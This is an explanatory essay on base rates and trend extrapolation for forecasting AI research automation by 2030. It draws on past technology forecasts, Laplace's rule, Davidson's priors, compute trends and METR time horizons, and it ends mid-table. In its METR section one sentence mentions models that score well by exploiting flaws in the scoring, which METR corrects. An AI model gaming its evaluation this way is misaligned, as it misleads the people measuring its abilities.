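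President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, asking scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Its designers considered space-based lasers, particle beams and swarms of small interceptors. The government spent about $30 billion over the next decade but deployed no shield. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that researchers would need at least another decade just to learn whether the beam weapons were feasible. The Soviet Union could also add warheads and decoys, often for less than it would cost to stop them. Some of the research led to the interceptors that the United States has deployed since 2004, but these are designed to stop only a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. The program clearly failed to reach its goal, but it is less clear that it missed its timetable, because Reagan had warned that the task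 might not be finished before the end of the century.

Under its Future Combat Systems program, the Army planned to replace heavy tanks with lighter vehicles, robots and drones linked by one network. It expected soldiers to need less armor because they would see the enemy first. In 2003 the Army expected a first brigade to be ready by about 2010. The estimated cost rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion in three years, as the Army tried to design vehicles that relied on many immature technologies. Roadside bombs in Iraq then undercut the idea that information could replace armor. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent more than $18 billion and received little except some sensors and small robots.

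Future Combat Systems grew out of a belief, popular in the 1990s, that computers, sensors and precision weapons were bringing about a "revolution in military affairs". Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution disputed this in a book published in 2000, forecasting rapid progress in computing but much slower progress in vehicles, engines and most weapons. In a 2018 retrospective he judged that he had been broadly right, though he was assessing his own forecasts and had started out as a skeptic. Despite his earlier skepticism, he expected in a companion paper that change would be faster in the two decades after 2020 than in the previous two, largely because of computing, AI and robotics.

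### The technologies that beat expectations

All the cases so far were chosen because they disappointed somebody, so they cannot show how often technologies fall short of their forecasts. They leave out, for example, technologies that experts dismissed.

In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that nobody would build an accurate intercontinental missile for a very long time. The Soviet Union flew one in August 1957. In 1997 an astrophysicist who followed the board game Go told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best humans. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players nineteen years later.

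Cheap drones in Ukraine are the most important recent example. Before Russia's 2022 invasion, Western forces mostly bought small numbers of expensive drones, some costing tens of millions of dollars. Ukrainian volunteers and small companies began fitting explosives to hobby-style drones that cost several hundred dollars, and by 2024 the country was making around two million drones a year. In early 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment.

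Forecasters had partly anticipated armed drones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) lists predictions from three 1990s sources that drone swarms would be able to destroy large numbers of ground targets. The surprise was how cheap the weapons became and how fast two armies at war adopted them. Kott and Perconti consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as falsely promising one, but their study, like most others, doesn't count such failures. Counting them would require a list of everything that forecasters could have predicted but didn't.

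### What researchers found when they counted

Several researchers have avoided handpicking failures by taking all the usable predictions from a set of old documents. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), one of the earliest such studies, compared American predictions with what followed. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000.

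The firm now known as BryceTech built a larger collection of forecasts, initially for the Pentagon. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published results from that work in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents on subjects from population to spaceflight. Kott and Perconti, both at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, studied only forecasts about ground warfare.

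| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate | Treatment of late arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process of fulfillment | Under 50% | Some counted as hits |
| Albright | 100 made in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges' average rating was "okay" or better | About 45% | Misses |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts of 11 years or more | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length, either side of the date | 14% | Misses beyond the window |
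| Mullins | 435 of 10 years or more, 128 of them on technology | Same 30% window, or the forecast's own range | 35% overall, 37% for technology | Misses beyond the window |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 made in the 1990s for 2020 | A tested system, a product on sale or experimental use, anywhere | 76% average score | Partial credit for partly realized forecasts |

The hit rates run from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that spread comes from the scoring rules. Under the 30 percent window, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 is a hit if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. It is a miss if the event happens in 2004, and also if it happens in 1995, even though the forecaster would have been right that it would happen by 2000. For a deadline question such as the one about 2030, early arrivals should count as successes.

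The effect is large in Mullins's data. After setting aside 12 extreme cases, Mullins had 423 forecasts. Of these, 236 (56 percent) came true at some point, but only 152 did so inside the window. The other 84 came true early or late and were scored the same as predictions that never came true. Albright's panel could rate a prediction "not yet" if it might still happen, but a forecast that most judges rated that way also counted against Kahn and Wiener.

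Kott and Perconti used a much more generous test. A technology passed if any advanced country had fully built and tested a system using it by 2020, even if no army had bought it in quantity. They deliberately left out adoption because it depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions and could give partial credit. Most of them gave very high scores to a prediction that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts, even though the Army had canceled most of Future Combat Systems, a program that had promised such vehicles. A technology can therefore succeed at the first level of the question, whether the capability exists, and fail at the second, whether a force uses it.

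Their 76 percent is probably somewhat too high. They excluded vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats. They scored the predictions by 2018, two years early, which could have denied the forecasters a few hits but also required the judges to look ahead. The list includes opposing predictions. One source predicted that a laser on an aircraft would be able to shoot down another aircraft, while O'Hanlon predicted that laser weapons would not be available on air or ground platforms, so at least one was likely to score well.

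In several of these studies, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other fields. Kott and Perconti's average was 87 percent for sensing, cyber and command systems and 65 percent for weapons, armor and vehicles. Albright found about 80 percent accuracy in computers and communication, against less than 50 percent elsewhere. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Albright suggests that steady gains in capability and steady falls in cost were already visible in 1967, and forecasters could extend them. If so, nuclear aircraft are the wrong comparison for AI, although early AI forecasts missed their dates by decades even though AI also runs on computers.

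In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those based on expert opinion. Fye and colleagues found experts best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods best at predicting when. Skeptics of AI forecasts usually attack trend-based forecasting, the method this part of the historical record favors. But Mullins's comparison is rough, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, which even predicted some things that already existed, including a light rocket weapon for soldiers much like the bazooka of 1942. Trends can also mislead badly, as in an example from *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). The historian Henry Adams used the doubling of coal output to predict that progress would shoot up in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

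Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat random guessing, which is more than the evidence supports. The statistical test could only detect methods that did worse than a guess, so passing it did not show that a method did better. Expert opinion scored 17 percent in the trimmed sample, compared with 21 percent for Mullins's theoretical guesser. The researchers also failed to verify more than 300 of the collected forecasts, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

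Kahn and Wiener's confidence is a more useful warning. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that they most likely expected about that share to come true, but about 45 percent did. One of the four worst-rated predictions was cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defense, a goal the government spent heavily on in the 1980s. Muehlhauser also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to say whether 45 percent was a good result.

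Wise's old study found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which bears directly on security forecasts. Expertise in the specific field made no difference to accuracy.

### Does hype follow a cycle?

Many executives and officials know the history of technology mainly through the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. In the chart, expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb gradually as people learn to use it. Gartner says that technologies usually take three to five years to complete the cycle and that some drop out along the way. People can use the chart to dismiss any disappointment as a stage or any enthusiasm as a peak.

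Researchers have found little support for the hype cycle as a law. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found results that did not fit. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the annual charts for an article that Machine Learning Times republished as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Speech recognition appeared nearly mature in 1995 but took decades longer, and many other technologies died. The blog post *Worth Reading* (2020), which summarizes Mullany's lessons, also includes the opposite error, that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they became mainstream.

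In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle to wide use, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never come back. If "coming back" means reaching wide use, these numbers imply that about half of all the technologies entered the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4) and about 30 percent stayed there. The rest took other paths, including cloud computing and solar power, which rose without a bust.

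These numbers depend on where Gartner's analysts chose to place each technology, and a technology still in the trough may yet recover. AI is especially hard to place because it has been through several booms and winters under the same name. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study that found that generative AI's users and investment kept growing, whereas the cycle predicts a bust. The chart's vertical axis measures expectations, so even a collapse in enthusiasm would be weak evidence about what the models can do.

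### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known modern case for slow change, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI will be powerful and compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, early users learn what it is good for, and then organizations and laws adapt. Different constraints limit the speed of each stage, and better models remove only some of them.

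Electric power in factories shows why the last stage takes so long. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove its machines through shafts and belts. According to a discussion of the essay published by O'Reilly, the first factories to electrify gained little. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor around the flow of work, which required new buildings and new ways of managing people. Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1882, but productivity in American factories surged only in the 1920s.

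In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept it, they write. They also consider technical progress easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about the years to 2026, which was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about how society would respond. Wise had found the same pattern in predictions made before the Second World War.

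*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer "AI is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually". The effects could start gradually and then accelerate. The objection is fair, since a slow start is compatible with both views. But the critic still needs a reason to expect acceleration, and the usual one is that AI will improve itself.

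Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made self-improvement central to his own reply. He also argued that evolution did not push human abilities to their limit, so AI has plenty of room to surpass people at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology has never fixed human ability, because people keep getting better tools, including AI. On self-improvement, they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better technical design can't remove them.

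Drones spread through the war in Ukraine much faster than electricity spread through factories. Two armies went through product design, early use and large-scale adaptation in about three years because soldiers who failed to adapt were dying. Factories faced no such pressure to electrify. A peacetime ministry may well adopt technology as slowly as those factories did, but an analyst who assumes forty years for every military technology will be wrong in a war. Drones were also cheap and needed little approval from above, whereas an AI system that plans operations on classified networks needs a lot of approval.

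The argument applies even less to AI research inside an AI company. The company that develops a model is also its first user, and it can use the model in its own experiments without waiting for a procurement office or a change in the law. Its staff still have to learn to use the model and still need computing power for experiments, but most of the barriers that delayed factory electrification are absent.

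For the 2030 question, then, the more relevant evidence is what AI can do in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research. That agrees with METR's finding that judgment remains a weakness, but two papers are a very small sample, and the study came out in July 2026, before the newest models.

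In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. His newsletter's summary of the talk gives self-improving AI as a possible cause of one. He said he was not losing sleep over that prospect. But an analyst cannot use the slow spread of electricity to rule out automated AI research by 2030, because Narayanan does not claim the framework would hold if such research set off a discontinuity.

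## Turning the record into a probability

To get a base rate from this record, the analyst first defines the event, lists the reference classes it might belong to, and decides which cases belong in each class before looking at their outcomes. Much can go wrong in these steps. The analyst then counts how often the event occurred in each class and corrects for small samples.

### Setting up the count

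The 2030 question is whether a capability will exist, so the past cases must also be about whether something existed. The slow electrification of factories is evidence about adoption, which belongs to a later level of the question.

Confusing adoption with capability can distort a forecast twice. Suppose 80 percent of a class of military technologies worked by their deadlines, and armies had adopted 30 percent of the whole class by then. An analyst who takes 30 percent as the chance that the capability exists is 50 points too low. If the analyst then multiplies that figure by the chance that an army adopts a working technology (0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 percent), the adoption forecast is 11 percent instead of 30, because it counts adoption delays twice.

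Forecasters have to decide which cases to include before they count, because people remember the famous failures. If 45 of 100 promised technologies arrived on time, but writers retold only one in five of the failures and one in fifteen of the successes, a reader would know of 11 failures and 3 successes and put the success rate at 21 percent. An enthusiast who collects stories of doubters proved wrong overestimates the rate. A rule such as "every dated prediction in these five reports" protects against both errors.

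The rules also have to distinguish technologies that arrived late from those that never arrived. In Mullins's sample, counting early and late arrivals as successes raises the success rate from 36 to 56 percent. The 2030 deadline allows about three and a half times as long as one of the AI Futures Project's simplest projections does, so a fair count would include technologies that arrived within that multiple of the promised wait. Simon and Newell's chess forecast would still count as a miss, since they promised ten years and it took forty.

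Success rates from small samples need correcting. If none of four comparable projects succeeded, the raw rate is zero, but a fifth could still succeed. The usual correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n trials, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This raises the estimate for the fifth project from zero to one in six, but it barely changes a rate of 45 in 100.

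### Laplace's rule and the 5 percent figure

Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, used the rule to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance, p, on every trial, and that before any evidence all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

For a run of failures, the rule follows from a short argument. It treats p as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Another number is drawn the same way for each year, and the year is a success if its number is lower than p. Seventy failures in a row mean that p is the lowest of 71 random numbers. Each of the 71 is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of this is 1/71. By the same reasoning, the chance of 74 failures in a row is 1/75. Given 70 years of failure, the chance that the next four years also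 fail is (1/75) ÷ (1/71) = 71/75.

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years later, nobody has built an AI that can do all the work of a frontier research team, so the chance that someone does by the end of 2030 is 1 − 71/75, or about 5 percent.

This number depends on several assumptions, some of them hard to believe. One is that a year of research in 1960 was as likely to succeed as a year in the late 2020s. The number also depends on the starting date. If the count begins in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, there are only 26 failures and the probability rises to 4/31, or 13 percent. The evidence is also thin. On Laplace's assumptions, there is about a 1-in-20 chance that the true yearly rate is above 4 percent, and a rate of 4 percent implies a 15 percent chance over four years.

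Using a year as the trial makes little difference after seven decades, but the choice can matter more when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial puts the chance of another decade without an earthquake at 2/3, while a colleague who counts ten yearly trials gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the length of a trial. After T years without the event, its chance in the next t years is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). With T = 70 and t = 4, this gives 5.4 percent, almost the same as the earlier estimate from yearly trials.

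But Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, gives poor guidance when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait. AI is such a case. Laplace's starting assumption implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon was.

Laplace's assumption also implies that success is certain if people keep trying forever. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses variants of the rule that allow for an event that never happens. Even a small allowance can change the forecast greatly. Suppose an analyst in 1956 gave a 10 percent chance that the goal was impossible and used Laplace's rule for the rest. Because the rule made early success very likely, 70 failures would raise the chance of impossibility to 89 percent, and the forecast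 for 2030 would drop from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. The forecast is so sensitive to the starting assumption that the method needs a better one.

### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson (2021) tried to supply it in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that AGI did not yet exist. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Such software could presumably do a research team's work, so the 2030 event should be at least as likely as AGI by the same date.

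His formula for the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 ÷ (N + n/v), where 1/N is the chance of success an analyst would have given the first trial and n is the number of failures so far. The number of imaginary successes, v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. The analyst must also choose a starting date and decide what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1. If v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k ÷ (N − 1 + n + k).

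To choose N, Davidson looked at how often comparable efforts had succeeded. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years, and then discounted them because he had picked successes. He also used a study of notable mathematical conjectures, which found that an unsolved one had about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. He settled on 1/300 for the first year of AI research, considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable, and called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

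If N is 300, the chance of success by the end of 2030 is 4 ÷ (299 + 70 + 4), or 1.1 percent. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Most of the skepticism comes from the starting guess, so the record of failure since 1956 is a weaker argument than it sounds.

Counting calendar years ignores the growth of the field, so Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as one trial. He set the odds so that a field growing 4.3 percent a year, the American average for research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. Judging by published papers, AI research had grown about 11 percent a year. At that rate each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials, so the 70 years since 1956 count as about 174 ordinary years of research and the next four count as about 10. The chance becomes 10 ÷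 (299 + 174 + 10), or 2 percent. The estimate rises because faster growth increases both the past failures and the future chances, while the 299 stays fixed. The calculation leaves out research done by AI itself, which would raise the estimate further.

Training compute has grown faster still. In one set of image-recognition results, seven years of better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 44, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, so each doubling of compute counts as about 3.3 ordinary years. By his figures, the compute in the largest training run doubled about 59 times between 1956 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. If, for illustration, that compute quadruples every year from 2020 to 2030, there have been 71 doublings so far,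 equivalent to 234 ordinary years, and there will be eight more, equivalent to 26. The chance is then 26 ÷ (299 + 234 + 26), or just under 5 percent.

The highest estimate comes from a variant with a late starting point, in which Davidson assumed that AGI was impossible until a training run matched two weeks of a human brain's computation, about 10²¹ operations. He then gave even odds of success by the time a run matched all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. With the same fourfold growth, this variant gives about an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, though Davidson called such hypotheses highly speculative.

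| What counts as a trial | Starting assumption | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year since 1956 | Laplace: 1/2 in the first year | 5.3% |
| A calendar year since 1956 | Davidson: 1/300 in the first year | 1.1% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 1/300, adjusted for faster growth | 2.1% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training run, from 1956 | Same, with compute quadrupling yearly from 2020 | 4.7% |
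| A 1% rise in the largest training run, from 10²¹ operations | Even odds by 10⁴¹ operations, same growth | 8.4% |

Davidson estimated the probability that AGI would be developed between 2020 and 2036. His central estimates were 4 percent based on calendar years, 8 percent based on researcher-years and 15 percent based on compute. After blending them and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

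A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide that Epoch AI published in 2022, objected that a "first trial" of AGI research has no clear meaning or sensible probability, and called the method useless. Davidson had anticipated part of this. He argued that the trials need not be real, because the formula can also express a spread of guesses about how much effort AGI will take. He also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. When he held the chance of success in the first century fixed, requiring two achievements raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, because it made early success less likely and later success more likely. The objection still has some force, because the guess about the first trial determines most of the answer and no data can settle it.

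The method also deliberately excludes everything known about what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. As of December 2026, that reason for lowering them is much weaker.

### The reference class problem

All the numbers in the table come from one reference class, the history of AI research, but the 2030 event also belongs to others. One is technologies that specialists have forecast in print. Albright's judges counted about 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as correct. Another is computing, where the figure was about 80 percent. An analyst could therefore defend 5, 45 or 80 percent as the base rate for the same event.

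Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and probability theory has no rule for choosing among the classes. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members. Averaging the three figures would give 43 percent, but that number would have no clear meaning.

The analyst can still find reasons to prefer one class. Kahn and Wiener were looking 33 years ahead, whereas the 2030 deadline is four years away. They also chose innovations they were confident about, so their record applies only to an AI forecast made with similar confidence. More importantly, they had already studied the trends of their day. An analyst who starts from their success rate and then raises it because AI is improving quickly will count some of the same kind of evidence twice. The history of AI research leaves out the trends, so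 it is the better starting point for an analyst who plans to add them later. The record of computing forecasts is more useful for judging how far to trust a finished forecast.

Fisher and Severini argue that most disputes about AI's future come from choices like these. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, with "skeptics", who doubt it. They say the two camps disagree more about history than about the machines. The camps differ over whether a machine could be intelligent and how anyone would know, how long a period a forecaster should study, and whether technology tends to accelerate, advance steadily or stall.

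Their best example is a long disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book on accelerating technology came from Modis's research. Kurzweil saw an exponential curve in it, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve that would soon flatten. Modis has also made a wrong forecast with his preferred S-curve. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but by early 2025 the American figure was about 92 percent.

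Fisher and Severini are right that choosing a class means taking a view of history. They add that science cannot settle the underlying questions, but this is less true of the 2030 event. That event concerns the work an AI can do, whether or not anyone would call the AI intelligent, and predicting it doesn't require believing that progress will accelerate forever. Four years is also well within the ten-year limit that the economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the skeptics they cite, set for his analysis of AI's effects. Fisher and Severini also think that belief in AGI drives companies and governments to race for it. If so, the chance of success in a given year depends partly on what people forecast, which undermines the arithmetic above.

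### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo has a different complaint, that people claim to be using base rates when they are doing something else. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he listed procedures he had heard people call the outside view, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involved a reference class. He put one of Cotra's forecasting models on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

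Kokotajlo worried that people were treating evidence for one forecasting procedure as support for others. Forecasting tournaments give some support to counting similar cases, but very little to a feeling that AGI is too strange to happen soon. He quotes someone who said that because nobody has seen AGI take off, forecasters must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases to count. He doesn't object to reference classes, but he asked people to stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the procedure they are using.

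The objection also applies to the 5 percent figure. Kokotajlo agrees with critics who say that a proper reference class needs a large sample and a tight analogy, and that anything looser is just an analogy. Seventy years of one field, with no successes, hardly meet that standard. An analyst who reports the figure should say that it comes from applying Laplace's rule to the years since 1956, and shouldn't present it as though the tournaments supported it.

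One reviewer of the essay answered that people misuse many good words, such as "truth", and that asking what a speaker means is enough. Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible, though he stood by his own. A more practical reply is that explicit counting catches mistakes that are easy to miss in a plausible argument. Some years ago, for example, some people argued that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers matched the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive once computers matched a human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had thought AI was at the insect level in the late 1980s, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated that milestone to the 1970s. Counting these earlier claims would have given people a reason to trust the new one less.

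An analyst who counts can still choose the reference class that gives the answer they want. The tournament forecasters had to choose their classes by judgment too, and those who reported using them still tended to be more accurate. Writing down the count also lets other people see the choice. A colleague who doubts the 5 percent can change 1956 to 2000, get 13 percent, and argue about which date is right.

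## Projecting AI progress from compute, efficiency and task length

Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 changes the historical estimate, but either way it leaves out what today's models can do. Trend extrapolation starts from those capabilities. Forecasters mostly project three series: training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which are inputs to a model, and time horizon, which measures the resulting capability. The three series aren't independent evidence, because more compute and better methods are much of the reason that time horizons grow. An analyst who raised a forecast once for each series would count some progress more than once.

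### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, researchers estimate compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on), then by six. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model afterward. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

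The other way to estimate compute is from the hardware. If a company runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but spends 40 percent of its capacity on useful work, the total is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Companies rarely publish the figures needed for either method for their newest models, so outsiders make rougher estimates from clues such as the size of a company's data centers.

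Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Another Epoch AI summary gives a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year and lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That range widens quickly in a projection. Over four years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 256, while sixfold growth multiplies it by nearly 1,300.

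Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth. Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Extending the fivefold trend therefore means assuming that companies will keep raising their budgets at about the same rate, which depends on the supply of chips, power and money.

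### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Researchers measure it by fitting a curve that relates models' performance to compute and release date, then calculating how much compute a later model would need to match an earlier one. In the image-recognition results that Davidson used, the compute needed halved about every 15 months. Language models have improved faster. In 2024 Anson Ho and other researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

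The range is so wide partly because performance is hard to compare across years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a test can't show which of two models is better if both score zero or both score 100 percent. Models improve so fast that each test is informative only briefly. To get around this, they used a statistical model that places many tests and AI models on one scale, so that two AI models can be compared even if they haven't been given the same test. The efficiency gains they estimated this way were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

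Effective compute combines the two series. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date. Take Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations as the start and project two years ahead:

- Training compute grows 5 × 5 = 25 times, to 1.25 × 10²⁸ operations.
- The compute needed for a given performance halves three times in 24 months, an efficiency gain of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
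- Effective compute is 1.25 × 10²⁸ × 8 = 10²⁹, or 200 times the starting value.

Someone using the methods of the starting date would need 200 times Grok 4's compute to match the new model. Effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, doubling in just under 3.2 months. If the errors in the two growth rates are unrelated, a 90 percent range is about 9-fold to 23-fold a year, or about 75-fold to 530-fold over two years. Most of that uncertainty comes from efficiency, which is harder to measure than compute.

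Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this with small models. They could explain less than a 100-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, whereas the earlier study implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows as models get bigger. If they are right, slower growth in compute would also slow measured gains in efficiency, and a forecaster who lowered only one of the two rates would still be too optimistic.

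A larger limitation is that effective compute doesn't directly indicate which jobs a model can do. Researchers can relate it to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text, but nobody knows how low the loss would have to be for a model to run a research team. Time horizons became popular with forecasters because they are measured in hours of human work, which are easier to relate to a job.

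### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that software can score.

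METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

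Next, the AI tries each task six times, with limits on how long it can work and how much text it can produce. METR's staff look for runs in which the model got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct them. The group then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

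P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon, h ÷ 2^(1.39/β).

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. Its 80 percent horizon is 40 ÷ 2^2.3, or about 8 hours. It would have a 77 percent chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 23 percent chance of completing a 160-hour task.

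A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work unattended. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does an AI with that horizon have a 50% chance of completing every 40-hour task, because success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

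### From seven months to 3.6 months

METR has published several doubling times, and they differ in both the tasks and the years they cover.

| Published | Models fitted | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original suite | About 7 months |
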